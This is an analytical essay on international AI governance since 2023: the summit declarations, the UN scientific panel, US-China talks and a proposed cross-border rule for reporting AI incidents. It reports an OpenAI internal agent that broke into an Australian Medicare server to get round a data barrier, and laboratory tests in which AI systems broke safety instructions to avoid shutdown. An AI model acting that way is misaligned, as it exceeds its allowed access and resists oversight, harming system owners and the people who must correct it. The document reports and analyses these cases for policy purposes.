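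Expertise may help less with bargaining. After the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, ORF Middle East, a think tank that follows the Gulf, warned that other governments would face similar disputes without America's legal authority over the company. The events of June support this. The Pentagon couldn't make Anthropic change its terms despite its technical knowledge, but the Commerce Department could make the company shut out foreigners within hours because it falls under American law. The European Commission, which has plenty of experts, lost its newly granted access to Mythos along with everyone else.

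Getting early access to models is the main obstacle for new testing institutes. After the order, Anthropic promised designated American government partners expanded access to its most capable models before release, and computing power to test them. It offered other governments nothing comparable, though it said it hoped the arrangement might become a template for global coordination. Kerry wants governments to review leading models together through the international network of AI safety institutes. Until companies agree to that, testers in Nairobi or Delhi can examine most American models only after public release.

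## What governments have agreed on AI risk since 2023

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union, including India, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, said that their AI safety institutes planned to share evaluation data and work on common testing guidelines. The ministers also agreed that AI models might deceive people and evade human oversight, which suggests that fear of digital colonialism does not stop governments from discussing catastrophic risks.

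### Bletchley and Seoul

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 warned of catastrophic risks from both misuse of AI and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The signatories listed in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) include China, India, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. They also called for help with AI capacity in developing countries, and they left each state free to classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. The declaration doesn't use the word "sovereignty", but governments worried about their sovereignty could accept the clause on classifying risks.

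The AI Seoul Summit produced two texts that are easy to confuse. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the first, which the Australian government published as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers' text, which came out the next day, was more specific and had far more signatories, including an Indian minister. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) show India as a notable absentee in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from Carnegie India, because their table comparing the summits counts only the leaders' text.

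The ministers' text is the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It describes two abilities that would make a model a severe risk:

- The model could meaningfully help a group that isn't a state to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons.
- The model could evade human oversight, or tend to, by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

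The ministers planned to define thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. Sixteen companies promised to set their own risk thresholds. According to the UK government, they came from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe. China's government did not join the ministers' statement, although it had signed the Bletchley Declaration.

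Signing a declaration requires little of a government. Britain and South Korea also chose whom to invite, so the three African governments that came were probably more interested in the subject than most. The two texts therefore show that several governments in these regions were willing to name loss of control as a danger, but not that they would spend money or give up a national project to prevent it.

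### Paris

By February 2025, when the AI Action Summit (2025) met in Paris, the focus had shifted to access to AI, trustworthy systems, competition, work, the environment and international cooperation. The summit's closing statement does not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control. Its signatories noted the voluntary commitments made at the two earlier summits, but not the thresholds that ministers had planned to propose by then. They wanted to avoid market concentration and wrote that countries "must have ownership of their transition strategies".

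China, India, the UAE, seven African states and the African Union Commission signed the 2025 Paris AI summit statement, but Saudi Arabia did not. The best-known countries to refuse were the United States and Britain. According to Singh and colleagues, the British government complained that the text was unclear on global governance and too weak on national security. The American vice president warned that Europe's heavy regulation could hold back innovation.

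Both governments then dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Singh and colleagues count 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley text, 14 in the Seoul leaders' text, 6 in the Paris text and none in New Delhi's. Word counts are a crude measure, and two of the six Paris references are in the sentence thanking the earlier hosts, but the largest drop still came in Paris.

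### New Delhi

The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) opens with a Sanskrit motto, *Sarvajan Hitaya, Sarvajan Sukhaya*, "welfare for all, happiness for all". A second motto, *Vasudhaiva Kutumbakam* ("the world is one family"), introduces the passage on sharing AI resources. The summit had three themes, which India called *sutras* (threads): people, planet and progress. The declaration has seven pillars, or *chakras* (wheels):

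1. **Human capital:** teaching people to use AI and retraining workers.
2. **Social empowerment:** wider access to knowledge and services.
3. **Secure and trusted AI:** security, industry's voluntary measures and technical fixes.
4. **Resilience, innovation and efficiency:** mainly the energy that AI consumes.
5. **Science:** shared research infrastructure.
6. **Democratizing AI resources:** cheaper access to the things a country needs to build and use AI.
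7. **Economic growth and social good:** spreading useful applications from one country to another.

The Indian hosts gave the text a civilizational style, but little of its content is specific to one civilization. Norway and Bolivia, for example, endorsed every pillar.

The declaration contains no binding commitments, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in its short text. Governments mostly "take note" of the charters and platforms their officials prepared, which in diplomatic language is weaker than adopting them. They promise to cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty". The word "sovereignty" appears in none of the three earlier texts.

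The declaration doesn't mention catastrophe. The closest passage calls for a deeper understanding of AI's "potential security aspects". A working group had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of tests and tools for poorer countries, which Singh and colleagues regard as a sign that India was still interested in safety. The declaration includes a similar platform called the "Trusted AI Commons", so the idea seems to have survived although the word "safety" was removed. The record doesn't show who removed it.

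| | Catastrophic harm or loss of control | Sovereignty and access | Signatories | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Both | Help with AI capacity; each state may classify risks its own way | 28 countries, EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul (ministers), 2024 | Loss of control and weapons, as "severe" risks | Shared benefits, training, linguistic diversity | 27 countries, EU | No | Yes |
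| Paris, 2025 | Neither | Access, competition, "ownership" of national strategies | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | Yes | No |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Neither | National sovereignty, affordable access | 90 countries, EU, a UN farming fund | Yes | Yes |

India, Kenya, Rwanda and the UAE signed all four. They accepted the 2024 text, which had a detailed paragraph on AI evading human control, and the 2026 text, which did not. This suggests that they were not the ones pushing hard to include the paragraph or to leave it out.

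Reports disagree about how many governments endorsed the New Delhi text. On 21 February 2026, India's IT minister said 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU. Vikaspedia (2026), an Indian government information site, gives a combined total of 91 countries and organisations. The foreign ministry lists 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, 92 entries in all. In April, Singh and colleagues counted the two organisations twice, reporting 92 countries plus the two organisations. Governments probably kept signing after the summit ended. The ministry's list includes twelve African countries. Nigeria and South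 Africa, which had both signed in Paris, are not on it, and neither is Qatar.

China was nearly absent from the summit, which opened the day before Lunar New Year, but it endorsed the declaration. The United States sent a large delegation and said in its statement that it strongly disagreed with any mechanism for the global governance of AI. The declaration it signed contains no such mechanism.

Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Sarvam, also signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in languages and cultures that AI serves badly. Fortune (2026) called these "a pair of safety commitments", though neither concerns dangerous abilities. The Seoul promises still stand for the sixteen companies that made them. Sarvam, an Indian company that plans a trillion-parameter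 model for cybersecurity and biomolecules, was not one of the sixteen, so it has joined only the milder New Delhi commitments.

The promise on languages may matter more than it appears to. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call it the first of its kind and credit years of research and advocacy for it. English-trained safety filters have missed much harmful text in Arabic. A company that kept the promise might find such gaps if it tested for requests about poisons as well as for fluency, but nothing obliges it to do so.

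The main complaint about the New Delhi summit was that its text was too general to matter. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), a commentary by Konstantinos Komaitis, notes that the text has no enforceable safety standards and no mechanism against bias, surveillance or job losses. Komaitis also faults the signatories for avoiding geopolitics. The official list of signatories supports his criticism, since it includes Russia and Ukraine, as well as the United States, Israel and Iran, which were at war within days of the summit. Rivals like these can all sign a text only if it commits them to almost nothing. Komaitis concedes that earlier summits didn't produce binding standards either, and he welcomes India's attention to health, farming and schools.

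### The United Nations panel and the Geneva dialogue

Komaitis found it especially striking that the New Delhi text doesn't mention the two bodies that the UN General Assembly had set up by consensus in August 2025, a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, did mention the panel in his speech in New Delhi. SpaceDaily reports that he wanted it to "make human control a technical reality".

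The consensus ended in February 2026, when the General Assembly confirmed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Eight members are from African countries, two from China, and one each from India and the UAE. The Indian member, Balaraman Ravindran, had chaired the committee that wrote India's national AI guidelines. Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa are the co-chairs.

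The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), published on 1 July, is the clearest evidence so far that scientists from these regions can address both sets of dangers in one document. The panel warned that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It found that reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that some systems had broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. It also reported that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 percent, and that most countries depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt. The panel also raised the risk of cultural homogenisation, which is close to what Malhotra feared.

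The members serve in a personal capacity, and none has to endorse every sentence, so the report doesn't bind or represent their governments. But it undercuts the idea that only Western experts take loss of control seriously. In the UN's press release (2026), Bengio warns that science can't currently rule out catastrophic harm, while the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian diplomat, worries about communities "dependent on systems built without them in mind".

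Governments discussed the report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Nearly 170 states and more than 4,200 people took part, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), an analysis by three legal scholars. It compared the written statements and found that governments agreed most readily on universal access to AI. It found very little in the statements about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace or security.

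Governments differed on whether to include human rights in their statements, but not along North-South lines. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, left them out, and so did Japan. The EU, Australia and Uruguay included them.

Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that in consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments ranked building AI capacity first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. The respondents outside government were presumably people already interested enough to take part, so their answers can't be taken as world opinion. But the split fits the African record, where ministers focus on growth and researchers worry about extraction or human extinction.

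The meeting produced no binding commitments. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports a call for cooperation and a demand from Guterres that any future agreement put safety first, particularly for children. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the panel, says that poorer countries lack the capacity to evaluate AI, audit its safety and help set standards. His complaint is about access, but filling the gap would also give more countries people who can spot a dangerous model. The dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027. Participants in the Brookings discussion pointed out that the dialogue's mandate covers only that one further session, whereas the panel has three years.

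### BRICS and the Red Lines call

The BRICS group of large emerging economies, whose members include China, India, the UAE, Egypt, Ethiopia and South Africa, reached its own position on AI a year before Geneva. At a summit in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025, its leaders covered AI in their main declaration and issued a separate statement on governing it. They wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, respect for each country's laws, and access to technology and training for poorer states. They accepted that governance should reduce risks, but wrote mostly about development. The statements closely matched what sovereigntist governments want, and those governments could cite them when opposing rules written in Washington or Brussels.

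India endorsed a central role for the UN in the BRICS text agreed in Rio, and the governments at Paris had reaffirmed their support for the UN panel and dialogue. The New Delhi text includes neither, and it is the only one of the three that the United States signed. India's own preferences don't explain the omission. The Americans may have insisted on it, or the hosts may have left the UN out to avoid an argument.

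Scientists and former leaders have asked for much more. In September 2025 Ressa used the opening of the General Assembly's high-level week to launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley ran it. Over 70 organisations signed at the launch, along with more than 200 prominent people, including Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, ten Nobel laureates, and the former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. Some employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed as individuals.

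The organisers suggested limits on risks including AI control of nuclear launches, systems that copy themselves, mass surveillance and social scoring. The list could cover the main fears of both a campaigner in Nairobi and a researcher in Berkeley. The deadline is less than four weeks away and governments have agreed on no such limits, though two of the call's signatories now chair the UN panel.

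### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two countries that could do most to prevent an AI catastrophe, have lately talked to each other more than their public statements suggest. They had a modest precedent in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Donald Trump's state visit to China in May 2026 was the first by an American president in nine years. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the visit with making talks on AI more pragmatic. Xi went to the United States in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue while Trump was still publicly rejecting guardrails. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*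 (2026) reports an agreement to open a line of communication on AI safety. The White House also said that both leaders would now use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

They met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the agreement would work, and Washington was tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies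 at the same time.

"Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike or that an officer wrote the software's instructions a year earlier. Until the two governments define the word, the understanding can't prevent much. It matters because it shows that both have been willing to discuss human control of AI, with little help from the summits.

### Why agreement has stayed weak

Governments have reached many agreements on AI since 2023, but almost none of them oblige anyone to prevent a catastrophe. People blame this on the priorities of the Global South, American refusal to agree, the rivalry between the United States and China, or the interests of AI companies.

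In Seoul, six governments from these regions agreed to name loss of control as a risk, which suggests that the Global South's priorities are not the obstacle to agreement on such dangers. Wider participation does not seem to explain the softer language either. References to safety fell to none as signatories rose from 28 countries to 90, but the fall began in Paris, and a UN panel with eight African members and three from the United States and Canada wrote bluntly about catastrophe. However, when governments in poorer countries choose the subject themselves, as the Group of 77 did in Geneva, they ask for access and training first. That pushes catastrophe down the agenda without anyone voting against it.

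American refusal is easier to test as an explanation because US policy changed on a known date. Before January 2025, the United States signed both texts that name loss of control, and in March 2024 it sponsored a UN resolution on AI that passed by consensus. Since then it has refused to sign the Paris statement, voted against the UN panel's members and rejected global governance of AI outright. Singh and colleagues see little interest among the leading AI countries in a watchdog like the one that inspects nuclear sites. The timing fits this explanation well, and so does the missing UN process in New Delhi.

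American opposition doesn't fully explain why these agreements are weak. The Paris statement avoided the subject of catastrophic risk even though the United States never signed it. France may have softened the draft to win American support, but it also had its own reasons to talk about investment. Even when the American government was willing to sign, in 2023 and 2024, it made only voluntary promises, so a change of president wouldn't by itself produce a treaty.

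Rivalry between Washington and Beijing should lead each to recruit allies and avoid any limit the other might evade, and much of this has happened. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring growth in AI at a summit of Pax Silica, the American-led group on chip supplies. In July, 29 countries signed up to China's cooperation organisation. Several people at the Brookings discussion feared that the two projects would divide countries into blocs on AI. Rivals should also find it easiest to agree where an accident would hurt both and neither has to open its laboratories. The understandings on nuclear and military decisions fit this description quite closely. Rivalry explains less about the summits, where China and the United States both signed the Bletchley and New Delhi texts.

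Companies would want commitments that are voluntary, self-assessed and inexpensive. Every corporate commitment since 2023 has been voluntary and self-assessed. The New Delhi commitments are also fairly inexpensive, because usage data and better Hindi are good for business anyway, and India was attracting more than $200 billion in AI investment at the same event. An American executive order of June 2026 also relies on voluntary cooperation. It asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to the strongest models before release, and it expressly creates no mandatory licence. Yet sixteen companies accepted risk thresholds in Seoul when governments pressed them, so the companies seem to have agreed to what governments asked for. Companies' influence is also the hardest to separate from American policy, since an administration that favours fast growth and a company that dislikes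 licences want the same text.

American refusal seems to best explain the timing and why no institution with its own powers has emerged. Company interests and the rivalry with China better explain why even the strongest texts were voluntary from the start. The priorities of India, the Gulf and Africa were the least important cause. None of the four summits proposed limits on computing power or open models, but those priorities would matter more if a government did.

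Switzerland could easily test this when it hosts the next summit in Geneva in June 2027. It could copy the Seoul paragraph on models that evade human oversight into its draft and see which governments ask to remove it.

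## How one rule on catastrophic risk could be accepted for different reasons

Even if every government in Geneva accepted a paragraph about AI that evades human oversight, none would have to act on it. A binding rule would need consent from governments that disagree about what AI is most likely to do to their countries, though they might not have to settle that disagreement first. Philosophers call it an overlapping consensus when parties accept the same rule for different reasons.

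### From Rawls to AI

The American philosopher John Rawls developed the idea in a 1987 article and in his book *Political Liberalism* (1993). He wanted to know how a free society can stay stable when its citizens hold religious and moral views that they will never reconcile. He answered that people can support the same principles for reasons drawn from their own views, without settling their deeper disagreements. A devout Protestant may support freedom of worship because she believes God wants faith to be freely given, and an atheist may support it because he thinks religion is none of the state's business.

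Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while it is too weak to win. Many Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe tolerated each other on those terms. People in an overlapping consensus would keep the rule even if they became dominant, because their own beliefs support it. This is a demanding test for rules on AI. If China backed a limit on frontier models only because American companies were ahead, it would probably lose interest once Chinese companies took the lead.

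Rawls had the citizens of one democracy in mind. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor later applied the idea across cultures, suggesting that Thai Buddhists and Western liberals could support the same human rights for different reasons.

The Chatham House essay on digital colonialism adapts the idea of a consensus to AI, with values drawn largely from the Global South and Europe, and not only from the United States or China. That might work for rules on credit software, which African and European governments could enforce in their own markets. It can't work for frontier models, because nearly all the companies that build them are American or Chinese. The essay also argues that Britain's proposed AI audits serve European dominance, so some Africans would be suspicious of any rule that requires testing.

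*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* expresses doubt that governments can agree on a broad digital compact, and divides a narrower agreement into two parts. The first is consensus on which benefits and harms matter, including harms that people in poorer countries have noticed and others haven't. The second is coordination and essential standards. The paper relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination, in which someone can dominate you by arbitrarily restricting your choices, even if you never notice. On this view, imposing a sensible rule about pathogens on Kenya could still be domination if Kenyans had no say in writing it.

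### A break-in at Medicare

A rule could require developers of frontier models to test them for loss of control and for misuse that could kill large numbers of people, and to report serious incidents to all member states within 72 hours. European law sets the same deadline for companies to report a leak of personal data after discovering it. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, usually within 15 days, but it doesn't require them to tell foreign governments.

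An incident in June 2026 shows what such a rule would have to deal with. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament. The agent failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

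This was a warning about loss of control, because nobody had told the agent to break in. It was doing a harmless task, hit a barrier and looked for a way round it. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a similar breach in Britain was "likely, if not inevitable", according to Bot Mutiny's *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Says an OpenAI Medicare-Style Breach Is Likely* (2026). He told AI companies, "if you can't adequately control the risks, do not release the system." That advice would not have helped Australia, because OpenAI hadn't released the agent. A rule that required testing only once a model was released would have missed it too, so the rule has to cover models that companies use internally.

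The breach was also an affront to Australian sovereignty, because a foreign company's software had entered a government server and the Australian government learned of it almost three months later. In *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, Stone (2026) says he first asked how a company had lost control of its own software, and later came to wonder what the company owed the officials left to deal with the result.

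It is less clear whether the breach violated sovereignty in the legal sense, because states disagree about whether a remote intrusion that does no damage is unlawful. In 2024 the African Union took one of the stricter positions, treating any unauthorised access by one state to computers in another as unlawful, but OpenAI is not a state. Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* says the model acted "of its own volition". That goes further than the evidence, since the agent was pursuing a task that people had given it. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). He could reasonably think both, since an intrusion can be wrong even when it does little harm.

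### What 72 hours would have changed

OpenAI says it discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, and Stone notes that it took another 30 days to tell the government. With a 72-hour deadline starting at discovery, Canberra would have heard roughly four weeks sooner, but the breach would still have gone unnoticed for 54 days. OpenAI found it only when it went back over billions of test and training runs, so a reporting rule also needs a duty to monitor agents while they work.

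The Australian side was slow as well. At 2.42 in the morning, OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for public tip-offs, and nobody looked at the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. If every member state received a report within 72 hours, many would have no one on duty to read it.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes the hack as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, and reports that OpenAI promised money for cyber defence and a local task force. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), also offers help in working out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. The Australian government plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise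 companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" or for refusing independent checks of their models.

The official review behind these plans was more tentative, recommending only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review sets no rule or start date. The government had itself suffered from a company's silence about the incident, but it published only the review's 18 recommendations and withheld the full report. Albanese suggested this was for reasons of national security.

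### How sovereigntists would read the rule

An Indian official who worries about the kill switch has a good reason to want the rule. India is a huge market for American chatbots, and a failure in one of them could reach Indian banks and ministries before anyone in Delhi heard of it. Opinion in India may be shifting. In 2025, a committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran saw no need for a separate AI law. After the summer's incidents, *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) called for independent system checks and tiered rules on access. The likely objection is that people in London and San Francisco would write the tests and then apply them to Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model, so newcomers would need permission from the companies they want to compete with. To help meet this objection, the threshold should depend on what a model can do, wherever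 its developer is based, and other members should accept tests by India's AI Safety Institute if it follows the common method.

Beijing already warns in its own safety framework that AI might outrun human control, and the rule would let Chinese officials hear quickly about accidents in American laboratories. The deadline is unlikely to bother them, since Chinese network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours since November 2025. But those reports stay in China, whereas under the rule Washington would learn where Chinese models fail while it was tightening restrictions on the companies that make them. Officials might also fear that foreigners would count censorship as a "serious incident". A closed list of technical events would deal with that fear. It could include unauthorised access to a computer system, a model copying itself or resisting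 shutdown, and real help with a weapon that could kill many people. Companies could report to their own government, which would pass the report on without code or design details.

This would let a government withhold bad news. Sending a copy to a small international secretariat at the same time would make that harder, but Beijing would probably resist this, and Washington might too.

The rule would give Gulf governments information about what happens on their own soil. If OpenAI moves into the data centre planned for Abu Dhabi, a dangerous incident could occur there without the Emirati authorities being able to detect it. Gulf governments would object to the words "all member states", since Iran, whose drones have hit Gulf data centres, might be one of them. Full reports could also expose computer systems to intrusion. In the Medicare case, a full report to every member in August would have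 told dozens of intelligence agencies how to get into the portal before Australian staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The report should therefore come in two parts, with full details for the affected state within 72 hours and a short notice for everyone else until the flaw is fixed. Gulf ministers might also ask that states following the rule be treated as meeting the safety conditions on American chip exports.

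African critics of digital colonialism could support the rule because it makes information flow to Africa instead of out of it. Someone guided by Ubuntu could support it because people owe a warning to those whose lives are connected to theirs. But the rule does nothing about data labellers' pay or lending apps, and a ministry with three AI specialists couldn't use a hundred reports a year. Money for African testers would help with the staffing problem, as would a shared desk at the African Union that received the reports and tested models in African languages. The desk would also let smaller countries "pool their sovereign interests", as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recommends. Labour conditions probably belong in a separate agreement, since every subject added to this one gives another government a reason to refuse it.

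### A state that refuses, then signs

The amendments can change a government's decision without changing its view of the danger. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose a government believes there is a 1 percent chance of an AI disaster in the next ten years that would do 1,000 units of harm to its country. It thinks joining the agreement would cut the chance by a fifth, to 0.8 percent, which would reduce the expected harm by 0.002 × 1,000 = 2 units. It puts the loss of autonomy at 5 units, because it would have to accept outside standards, disclose embarrassing incidents and stop shielding its national champion.

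2 − 5 = −3, so it refuses.

The other members then offer guaranteed access to frontier models, which the government values at 3, and training and equipment for a testing institute, which it values at 2.

2 − 5 + 3 + 2 = 2, so it signs.

The country still puts the chance of disaster at 1 percent. Without the offer, it would have accepted the rule only if someone had convinced it that the chance was above 2.5 percent. Diplomats who spend years arguing about the probability of catastrophe may therefore be choosing the harder way to reach agreement.

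This example assumes a generous safety gain from joining, since most of the benefit would come from American and Chinese developers behaving better, which a small country would enjoy whether it signed or not. If joining cut the chance of catastrophe by only a fiftieth, the gain would be 0.2, and the same offer would barely be enough.

The government also has to believe that the promised access will last. If it puts the probability of that at *q*, it signs only when 2 − 5 + 3*q* + 2 is above zero, so *q* must be greater than a third. Few governments would have been that confident after Washington's order to Anthropic in June 2026.

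Only part of the bargain would count as an overlapping consensus in Rawls's sense. A state that signs to get model access might leave when the access ends, so that part is a modus vivendi. Testing capacity gives a sovereigntist a lasting reason of their own to support the rule, because a government that can examine foreign systems has more control over what its hospitals and ministries use.

### Inspections in exchange for reactors

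Governments have made a bargain like this before. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections of their nuclear material. In return, members recognised a right to peaceful nuclear technology and agreed to share it. Nearly every country joined, some because they feared their neighbours and others because they wanted reactors.

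The four regions have accepted nuclear controls on different terms. In 2009 the UAE gave up enriching uranium in an agreement with the United States, then bought four reactors from South Korea. African states agreed on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1996, after South Africa had dismantled its bombs. China denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty for years as a superpower monopoly, then joined it in 1992. India has never joined, because the treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. Jaswant Singh, soon to be foreign minister, called this "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. Ten years later India accepted inspections of the reactors it classed as civilian in exchange for nuclear trade. An AI rule that exempted today's leading companies or their home countries would invite a refusal like India's.

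The bargain has also failed badly. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors while it was a member of the treaty, and North Korea left in 2003 and built bombs. Cheating on an AI rule could be easier, because a model can be copied onto a hard drive and inspectors cannot weigh it as they can uranium.

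The closest precedent for the reporting half of the rule is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. In April 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about Chernobyl until Swedish monitors had picked up the radiation. Governments on both sides of the Cold War adopted the convention five months later. It requires a state to notify countries that a release could affect, and to keep a contact point available at all times. A contact point like that could have saved Australia the day and a half that OpenAI's email went unread. Governments didn't need to agree about communism or nuclear power to adopt the convention, but a disaster had pushed them to act, and the Medicare breach was much milder.

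### Starting with the easier parts

Some researchers would postpone the difficult negotiations. For *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a 2026 research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed 17 diplomats, officials, technical experts and others, and interviewed several specialists. Respondents thought governments could most easily cooperate on training and capacity-building, incident reporting, and a shared vocabulary for risks. They thought sharing details of advanced models or access to computing power was least feasible.

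Ebner and colleagues therefore recommend starting with agreed risk categories and a non-binding system for reporting incidents across borders. An international organisation would then lead work on standards. They also want companies to send engineers who build the models to the talks instead of policy staff. They see these steps as leading to binding rules, not replacing them.

Seventeen respondents can't speak for the world's governments, but their answers help in judging the bargain. They thought testing capacity, the cheaper half of the offer, was feasible. Guaranteed model access is more doubtful, although letting a foreign institute use a model under supervision reveals much less than sharing its design. If the government in the example received only the testing capacity, its sum would be 2 − 5 + 2 = −1 and it would still refuse.

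Starting small could also lower a government's estimate of how much autonomy it would lose by signing. After two years of exchanging reports without harm, it might cut that estimate from 5 to 3. It would then sign in return for the testing capacity alone, since 2 − 3 + 2 = 1. Nobody has tested whether voluntary reporting makes governments less wary, and a leaked early report could make them more wary.

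The survey also bears on who should receive the reports. Respondents rated companies 2.54 out of 5 on average for trustworthiness, openness and similar qualities, and academic researchers 3.67. The sample included few company representatives, which may have lowered the companies' score. Still, a system that let companies decide what counted as serious would start with little trust.

### When signatures are not enough

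Critics could say that shared words hide different aims. Scholars already argue about whether Chinese and Western officials mean the same thing by AI safety. The experts Ebner and colleagues interviewed often used "lack of control" to mean that the public had lost its say over companies, whereas an AI researcher would mean that people could no longer stop a machine. Two governments could sign the same sentence with these two meanings in mind.

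A closed list of reportable events removes much of the ambiguity. Narayan spoke mainly about control and Stone about public power, but both would have agreed that an agent had entered a server without permission. Governments with different aims will still disagree about some cases, such as whether a developer has anything to report when a stranger removes the safeguards from its open-weight model.

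A harder objection is that side payments get governments to sign but not to comply. Suppose the government in the example receives its benefits on signing and can't lose them. If it ignores the rule, it keeps benefits worth 5 and gives up no autonomy, whereas a government that complies ends up with 2. Now suppose that a government caught cheating loses the benefits, and call the chance of being caught *d*. Cheating is then worth 5 × (1 − *d*), so complying is better only if *d* is above 0.6. The benefits should therefore arrive gradually and depend on compliance. But a sovereigntist will distrust access that other members can withdraw. Letting the members vote on withdrawal would be more reassuring than leaving the decision to Washington.

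The rule's heaviest duties also fall on the United States and China, which would receive none of these payments. Each would get the other's incident reports, but that may not be enough for an American administration that rejects global governance of AI. Other countries have some leverage as customers. They could agree to buy only from developers that follow the rule, and India's market would make that a serious threat. The threat would work only if Indians were prepared to give up the best models for a while, and the anger in June showed how much some of them wanted those models. Abungu and colleagues warn that AI governance is only as good as the worst-governed country, company or technology. This gives the big powers a reason to want small countries in the agreement, though a big power could also be the worst governed.

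Those who report a danger can also suffer for it. When South African scientists reported the omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days. AI companies that reported incidents would expect to lose customers and face lawsuits. Combining the heavy penalties that Australia plans for late reports with lighter ones for prompt reports would reduce the incentive to hide incidents.

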